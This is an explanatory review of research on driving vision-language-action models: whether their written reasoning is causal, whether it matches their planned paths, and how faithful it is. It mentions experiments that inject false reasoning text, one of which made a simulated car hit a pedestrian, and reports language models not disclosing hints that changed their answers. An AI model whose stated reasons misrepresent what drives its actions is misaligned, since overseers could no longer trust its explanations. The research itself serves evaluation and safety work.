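Interventional questions are about what will happen if something is changed, while counterfactual questions are about how a past event would have differed. The answer to a counterfactual question must therefore be consistent with the other facts of the scene. For example, if a car stopped behind another car at a red light, whether it would still have stopped at a green light depends partly on the car in front.

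1. Change the light to green.
2. Change whatever depends on the light. The car in front would have driven on.
3. Leave everything else as recorded.
4. Check whether anything still blocks the road. Nothing does, so the car would not have stopped.

If the car in front had broken down, it would have stayed put in step 2, and the answer would be the opposite.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction and argues that earlier driving research often called interventions "counterfactual". By that standard, Counterfactual VLA mostly reasons about interventions, since it considers the result of a plan the car hasn't yet carried out.

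To produce the answers, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 first drew a causal graph of each scene. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 graphs, most often by reclassifying a supposed cause as a distractor. Language models then wrote the questions from the reviewed graphs. In a blind check of 365 questions, a person disagreed with only three of the official answers, so wrong labels can't explain much of the tested models' error.

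### Paths for scenes that never happened

CausalDriveBench supplies a reference trajectory for questions that imply the car would drive differently. In one example, the car is turning left at 4 m/s, and the question adds a pedestrian who steps onto the crosswalk in its path. The recording contains no such event, so the researchers had to construct the car's response.

1. A language model checks that the answer really implies different driving, and lists any other road users whose behaviour the question fixes.
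2. Software or a second language model gives each altered road user a position, heading and speed.
3. The second model places the car's waypoints one at a time, half a second apart. Software checks each for collisions, lane position and abrupt changes, and the model revises any that fail.
4. Software smooths the path and checks it again for collisions and for leaving the road.

The final check removed 177 of 1,177 candidates. Of the 1,000 that remain, 209 belong to intervention questions and 791 to counterfactual ones.

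These checks show that a path is possible, but not that a human would have chosen it. If the pedestrian steps out, stopping early, stopping late and slowing to let them pass could all be safe, but the benchmark scores closeness to only one of them. The limit on abrupt changes also allows speed to drop by at most 1.5 m/s between waypoints, a deceleration of 3 m/s², so a reference path can't include an emergency stop.

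### What the models got right

The benchmark has 6,072 yes-or-no questions and 1,213 with four options, so random guessing would score 45.8%. The table lists ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models (marked with an asterisk). The errors are average distances over three seconds, first for the recorded scene and then for scenes altered by an intervention.

| Model | Questions correct | Error, recorded scene | Error, altered scene |
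|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2* | 70.6% | 1.79 m | 3.46 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 5.69 m |
| Qwen3-VL* | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 5.76 m |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 4.34 m |
| InternVL-3.5* | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 4.81 m |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 7.88 m |
| UniDriveVLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 2.90 m |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 4.30 m |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | 4.53 m |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 1.97 m |
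| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 2.70 m |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 5.07 m |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 4.51 m |

The bottom four scored below chance, which ignorance alone wouldn't explain. One possible cause is answer format, because answers the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong. ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions and 68.7% on the others, and Chembu and colleagues attribute this gap to format.

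Another is a habit of answering "yes". Alpamayo 1.5 was right only 17% of the time when asked whether a conspicuous distractor was causing the car's behaviour. The correct answer to these questions is "no", and random guessing would score 50%. Nearly half of all the questions concern distractors, so such a habit would substantially lower the overall score.

Two other language models graded the written reasons from 0 to 2. All 13 models did worst on recognizing the conditions under which an effect holds, averaging 0.54. ORION answered most questions correctly, but its reasons averaged 0.19 across all grades.

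### The cost of learning to drive

Four of the driving models have a closely related model among the general-purpose ones, so Chembu and colleagues could estimate how driving-specific training affected the answers.

| General model | Driving model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | OpenREAD | −2.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL | UniDriveVLA | −11.2 points |
| InternVL | RecogDrive | −8.7 points |
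| Cosmos-Reason2 | Alpamayo 1.5 | −33.7 points |

The InternVL comparison is looser than the others, because RecogDrive started from InternVL3 and the benchmark tested the later InternVL-3.5.

The paper attributes the spread to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. OpenREAD was rewarded for answering open-ended driving questions correctly, regardless of the path it planned. RecogDrive's reinforcement learning changed only its planner. Alpamayo was rewarded in part for agreement between its text and its path, and Chembu and colleagues suspect that this tied its reasoning to explanations of typical driving.

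That explanation is plausible for OpenREAD, whose reward trained the skill that the benchmark measures. The evidence is weaker for the other models. The main text attributes the gap between OpenREAD and UniDriveVLA entirely to rewards, but the appendix doesn't list UniDriveVLA among the models that had reinforcement learning. RecogDrive lost accuracy although its language model had no reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning can reduce accuracy by itself. It may also have caused most of Alpamayo's loss, since NVIDIA trained the model to write one or two short sentences in a fixed style. Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared three reward designs and didn't retrain any models. Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning would separate the effect of rewards from that of supervised fine-tuning.

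They did find signs of the damage inside Alpamayo 1.5. For questions at the first three levels, the vectors in its last ten layers varied along only about 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason2, and these layers hardly changed the predicted next word. OpenREAD showed no such collapse. The collapse in Alpamayo suggests that it lost more than its balance between "yes" and "no" answers. Its accuracy at picking the active object from four options also fell, from 87% in Cosmos-Reason2 to 47%.

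Unfamiliarity with question answering only partly explains the poor results. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *Alpamayo-R1.5*, lists user question answering as a new feature. SimLingo's results are easier to explain, because it learned to drive in a simulator with a single front camera and was tested here on real streets.

Chembu and colleagues propose rewarding causal reasoning directly, but Oh and Lee's results are a reason for caution. They trained models on accident videos to reason about counterfactuals before choosing to stop, slow down or keep going. With this reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in cases that called for stopping, but fell from 59% to 45% in cases that called for keeping speed. The models had become more cautious but no better at finding causes. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed their decisions about as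 often as hiding an irrelevant one.

### Why a correlation of −0.1 shows little

Across the 13 models, the correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error on the recorded scenes was −0.1. The correlation would be strongly negative if models that answered better also planned better. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled".

With 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5. Error on recorded nuScenes drives is also a poor measure of planning here, because recent motion alone predicts most of the paths. For scenes altered by an intervention, the averages in the table give a correlation of about +0.3, which is in the wrong direction but could also be due to chance.

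Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero wouldn't show that any one model ignores its reasoning. For example, one model might answer 40% of the questions correctly and have a precise decoder, while another answers 70% correctly but has an imprecise decoder. Even if both models' paths followed their text completely, the second model would produce the worse path despite reasoning better. Differences between decoders are large here, with errors on the recorded scenes ranging from 0.68 to 8.10 metres.

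The altered trajectories come closer to testing dependence, because the same model plans for the same scene with and without the imagined change. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. WiseAD did best, changing its path in the right direction 49% of the time, even though it scored below chance on the questions.

A model that doesn't change its plan can still show a large rise in error, which the paper treats as a sign that the model swerved too far. Suppose the recorded car travels at a steady 10 m/s, and a model plans to keep that speed whether or not the question adds a pedestrian. Its path matches the recorded drive perfectly, but over the benchmark's six waypoints it is on average 3.8 metres from a reference path that brakes at 2 m/s². Failure to react probably explains most of RecogDrive's rise from 1.19 to 4.30 metres.

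The test also requires a model to plan against what it sees, because the cameras still show the original scene. That would be undesirable on the road. The 791 counterfactual reference trajectories start 1.5 seconds in the past, but the published example prompts define positions relative to the car's "current position" and don't mention the shift, so a model could reason correctly and still answer for the wrong moment. The prompts also require Alpamayo 1.5 to write its waypoints as text, although a separate decoder normally computes them. If the researchers scored that text, the errors are weak evidence of how the model plans in ordinary use.

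### Five contradictory reasons in one scene

Chembu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning text in a scene where the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five replacements called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, hard acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. A planner that used the text should have produced five different paths.

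Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path each time, whether it had all its inputs or lacked the images, the motion history or both. OpenREAD's path responded only when the researchers hid the images, and responded more when they also hid the motion history. They conclude that, in this scene, these models' paths don't depend on their reasoning.

Testing only one scene matters because the text's influence can depend on what the model sees. *VLADriveBench*, which also inserted text into Alpamayo 1.5, found that the influence varied with how prominent the obstacle was. In simulation, the claim that the road was clear made the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, but had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. In the single scene tested here, the clear view of a green light and an open intersection could likewise have outweighed the text. Chembu and colleagues also judged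 the paths by eye from plots, so they may have missed a small effect. On an empty simulated road, inserting a pedestrian into the text shortened Alpamayo's predicted movement over two seconds by only 35 cm on average, and the unfamiliar simulator images probably exaggerated that difference.

Neither explanation fits the result without images or motion history, where only the text could guide the path. Either the decoder ignored the inserted text completely or never received it. Repeating the procedure in a scene where text is known to move the path would distinguish the two. The second possibility is worth checking because Manalu and colleagues, in a larger editing study on real drives, found that changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did move its path.

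## Editing the reasoning of four driving models

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea published a broader test of whether a driving model's path depends on the reasoning it writes. They rewrote the reasoning of four released models in hundreds of recorded scenes and measured how far each planned path moved. The DriveMind experiments mostly compared models trained on different data. This test changed only the text and kept the model, images and random seed fixed, so any consistent shift in the path must come from the edit.

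The four models are AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION. AutoVLA writes its action tokens directly after its reasoning, while the Alpamayo models have a separate decoder that reads the language model's cache. In ORION, the text has a more limited way to influence the planned path. The team left out some models, including OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't receive the reasoning. The results therefore cover models in which the reasoning could affect the path, and may overstate its influence in driving VLAs generally.

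### ORION's planning token

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi. One module compresses the camera images and adds information from up to 16 earlier frames. A language model then answers questions about the scene and the right action. A special planning token follows those answers, and the language model's final vector at that position goes to the planner. According to *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), this vector has 4,096 numbers. The planner turns it into several candidate paths covering three seconds, and the navigation command selects one.

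In the crosswalk scene, the answers might mention the pedestrian and recommend slowing down. The planning token can attend to both those answers and the compressed images, so its vector may encode "brake" because of the answers, the images or both.

Fu and colleagues connected the two parts with a variational autoencoder, a network that represents data as probability distributions in a compressed space. During training, separate branches map the planning vector and the recorded path to distributions, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two. On the road there is no recorded path, so the planner decodes waypoints from the vector's distribution alone.

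This worked far better than writing coordinates as text. With the same cameras and language model, the text version had a driving score of 42.2 on Bench2Drive, compared with 77.7 for the full design. Training the model to answer questions as well as plan raised the success rate from 44.7% to 54.6%, which is about 22 more of the 220 routes. As with EMMA, the gain may come from the training alone.

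### Five edits and a paraphrase

The table applies the study's five edits to the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian entering the crosswalk."

| Edit | What changes | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The text disappears | No text |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens take its place, at the same length | A column of dots |
| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces it | "Accelerate to keep up with the car ahead." |
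| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | "Speed up because the pedestrian is leaving the crosswalk." |
| Negate | A fixed template contradicts the decision | "The road is clear, so the car can keep its speed." |

Delete and filler test whether the model needs any text at all. The other three edits keep a readable sentence but change its meaning.

Even a harmless change of wording can disturb a network slightly. The team therefore had a language model paraphrase each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the resulting shift:

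effect of an edit = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase

The path shift is the average distance (ADE) between the new path and the one the model planned with its own text, so it measures change rather than error. Suppose the paraphrase "Brake for the person stepping onto the crossing" moves the path by 0.2 metres and the mistake in the table moves it by 0.8 metres. The effect of the mistake is then the difference, 0.6 metres. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the path more than the mistake does.

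The models plan over different periods and react differently to any disturbance, so Manalu and colleagues also blanked the camera images and measured how far each model's path moved. They used that distance as a scale. For Alpamayo 1.5, the mistake edit had an effect of 0.639 metres and blank cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres:

0.639 / 3.28 = 0.195, or 19.5%

A false decision in the text therefore moved the path about a fifth as far as losing the cameras did.

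### Presence of text or meaning of text

The next table shows every effect as a percentage of the camera effect. The data are 799 scenes from DriveLM's validation set and 349 recorded driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
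| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether reasoning text is present. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with dots moves its path much further than replacing its decision with one from another scene. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to what the text says. All three changes of meaning move its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the text moves it hardly more than paraphrasing does. So Alpamayo 1.5 seems able to plan much the same path without its reasoning, but a false reason can still change that path.

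The large effect of deletion on AutoVLA may be due to the unfamiliar input it creates rather than the model's need for the text. AutoVLA learned to output actions after either a fixed phrase for skipping the reasoning or a full explanation. Deletion leaves the opening for slow mode with nothing after it. This input may not have appeared in training, and a network can behave oddly on such inputs.

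The edits also covered different amounts of text. The three edits that changed the meaning replaced all of Alpamayo's short explanation, but they replaced only the section that justifies the action in AutoVLA and only the justification after the recommended action in ORION. ORION's transcript could therefore still contain a recommendation to brake just before a justification for speeding up, which could make ORION look less sensitive to meaning than it is.

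*VLADriveBench*, by another group, suggests that the finding for ORION holds anyway. It replaced ORION's answers at every round of questions, in the simulator that supplied the model's training data. On an empty road, inserting one text that ORION had written before braking shortened the predicted movement over three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same text with its words shuffled, which destroyed its meaning, shortened the movement by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's path evidently responds to learned patterns in the tokens of its text rather than to the reasons they express.

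Alpamayo-R1 falls between the two patterns because it reacts to mistakes but barely to swaps or negations. Reinforcement learning could explain why Alpamayo 1.5 is more sensitive, and Manalu and colleagues treat it as the only difference between the two models. But NVIDIA also gave 1.5 a newer base model, which could explain it too. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can improve the path by means other than better reasoning. In a human evaluation of 200 samples in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Alpamayo's path often improved after reinforcement learning even though its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

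### How small is 19.5%?

The camera effect is a useful common scale, but it doesn't show how fully a model followed the edited text. In the crosswalk scene, keeping speed instead of braking at 2 m/s² would shift the car's position by about 14 metres, on average, over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans. An effect of 0.64 metres would be a very weak response to that change of decision. But if the edit changed a half-metre nudge to the left into the same nudge to the right, following it fully would move the path by a metre at most, so 0.64 metres would be a strong response. The study averages over many kinds of decision and doesn't compare each new path with the manoeuvre in the false text.

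An average can also hide a few large reactions. If the path moves by 6.4 metres in one scene out of ten and doesn't change in the other nine, the mean is again 0.64 metres. Distance also doesn't measure direction, so a path that moves the wrong way counts as much as one that follows the text.

Blank images are also an unusual input for a driving model. If a model relies mainly on the car's recent motion, blanking the images might change its output very little, and dividing the effect of a text edit by that small change would make the text look influential. The percentages are best for comparing edits within one model. They are not shares of a decision, so the effects of text and cameras need not add up to 100%.

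### Erasing the object that the model named

The text edits don't show whether the reasoning itself responds to the scene. To test this, the team erased the object cited as the reason for a model's planned path, then had the model generate new reasoning and plan a new path.

1. Software extracts the object from the text, such as "the pedestrian entering the crosswalk".
2. A detector finds it in each camera view, and another model traces its outline through the successive frames.
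3. People check and correct the outlines.
4. An image-editing model fills in the background and removes traces such as shadows and reflections.
5. People discard scenes in which something still gives the object away, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and did not include ORION. In every case, the new reasoning no longer mentioned the erased object. This is encouraging because a model that had only memorized common explanations might still have mentioned an erased pedestrian.

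The path did not always follow the reasoning text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the paths by hand but do not report how many had such mismatches, so the problem may be common or rare.

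This test can't show that the text controls the path. Erasing a pedestrian changes the images, and the decoder may respond to those directly. An unchanged path is also ambiguous, because the researchers kept the car's recorded motion. If the driver had already slowed from 12 to 10 m/s for the pedestrian, the motion history still shows that slowing after the pedestrian is erased, and a model could reasonably continue it.

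Adding a hazard gave a less encouraging result than removing one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, researchers used an image generator to put fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%, but it did both together, for the right reason, in only 4.6%, or about three scenes. None of the tested models had trained on generated images, and another AI model did the grading, so these rates are weak evidence of performance on real roads. Still, they suggest that dropping a missing object from an explanation is easier than recognizing a new danger and acting on it.

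### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared stated and planned directions without editing anything. They selected outputs whose text included a definite move to the left or right, then checked which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Text and path agree | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
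| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

AutoVLA's path matches its text far more often than Alpamayo 1.5's does, even though changing the meaning of the text mostly has little effect on the path. In this it resembles the imaginary model B. Its navigation instruction may be part of the reason, because an instruction to turn left can lead to both the sentence and the path without either depending on the other. On DriveLM, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, so many of these manoeuvres were probably turns.

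For Alpamayo 1.5, the endpoints lay only 0.01 metres apart, and 46% agreement is no better than chance. But Alpamayo's reasoning often describes small nudges, which can easily be missed when only the endpoint is measured. At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a barely noticeable right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, staying in the lane over that distance puts the car about 4.1 metres to the right of where it would be if it had driven straight. If it also nudges half a metre to the left, it ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the test counts a correct manoeuvre as a contradiction. A car that nudges around a parked van and returns to the middle of its lane may show no sideways movement at the end.

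People who judged paths in context found much more agreement between text and path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations of real drives. They excluded 50 whose reasoning was wrong, unsafe or incoherent, and found that the path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. They also built automatic checkers with four different judge models, all of which detected mismatches more accurately when given the path's position relative to the lane instead of raw coordinates.

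Their figure includes decisions about speed and leaves out bad explanations, so it isn't directly comparable to the 46%. But it suggests that the endpoint test is a poor measure for Alpamayo. A mismatch in about a quarter of sound explanations is still a lot for a system meant to explain its driving.

### The disagreement over Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues found that inserting reasons did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path in one green-light scene. They call this result an "existence proof", which is fair, since one scene can show that the text sometimes has no effect, but not that it never has one.

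The editing study covered 349 driving events with three random seeds, and it measured distances instead of judging plots by eye. A separate team using different software found a similar result for Alpamayo 1.5. In simulated driving for *VLADriveBench*, repeatedly inserting text about a stopped car when the road was empty made Alpamayo 1.5 travel 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. In single predictions, text that called for acceleration moved the path slightly forward, which is the right direction. The unfamiliar simulator images may have exaggerated these effects, but they can't explain an effect on real drives.

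An average effect of 0.64 metres is consistent with the text having no effect in some scenes, such as the green-light one. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that inserted text left the path unchanged even without images or motion history, unless that text never reached the decoder. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of Alpamayo's decoder reads the cache from the matching layer of the language model. New text therefore reaches the decoder only if the experimenter recomputes the cache, as the *VLADriveBench* team did.

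The larger study provides stronger evidence. Alpamayo 1.5's path depends on the meaning of its reasoning, but the effect is modest on average and probably absent in some scenes.

### The same tests in language models

The editing method comes from research on language models, where experimenters shorten a chain of thought or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes. A driving model's path can reveal smaller effects than an answer can, because it can shift by centimetres. Recent work on language models also shows the limits of such tests. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning, which changed the answers, but the models did not disclose that influence when asked. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether written steps influence the output from whether they represent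 the model's hidden computation. A driving model could respond to the word "pedestrian" without mentioning the main cause of its braking. Testing for that requires changes inside the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) switches off internal features instead of editing words. Features that were active both with and without written reasoning accounted for nearly all of the measured effect, and those active only during reasoning added nothing. Manalu and colleagues themselves cite warnings that no single test settles whether reasoning is faithful.

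### When ignoring the text is safer

Every edit that changes the meaning of the reasoning gives the planner false text with accurate images. If the text describes a clear road while the cameras show a pedestrian on the crosswalk, the car should brake. A model that brakes will score low on sensitivity to its reasoning, so a low score can come from a planner that never uses its text or from one that overrides the text when the images clearly contradict it. The simulated tests with a pedestrian and a stopped car suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes overrides its text, but only when the obstacle is hard to miss.

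The strictest definition of faithfulness would rule this out. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* gives a version in which the scene may affect the path only through the written steps. If someone changes the final step from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever its cameras show. Such a model would be easy to interpret, but a false step could make it drive onto an occupied crosswalk.

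Of the 150 explanations that Yu and colleagues examined, 43 misdescribed the scene or made claims the images didn't support. Their sample deliberately covered unusual situations, so the rate in ordinary driving may be lower. When the explanation was sound, paths that departed from it were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than paths that followed it (2 of 74). The departures may not have made the paths unsafe, since difficult scenes could cause both.

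In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues at Li Auto (2026) measured how much harm a strong dependence on text can do. They replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning while keeping the images the same, and the model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then trained models to decide first and explain afterward, so a mistake in the explanation couldn't change the decision. In both driving and robotic manipulation, these models did better than models that reasoned first and models that gave no reasons. The models also differed in training, so the order alone may not account for the gain.
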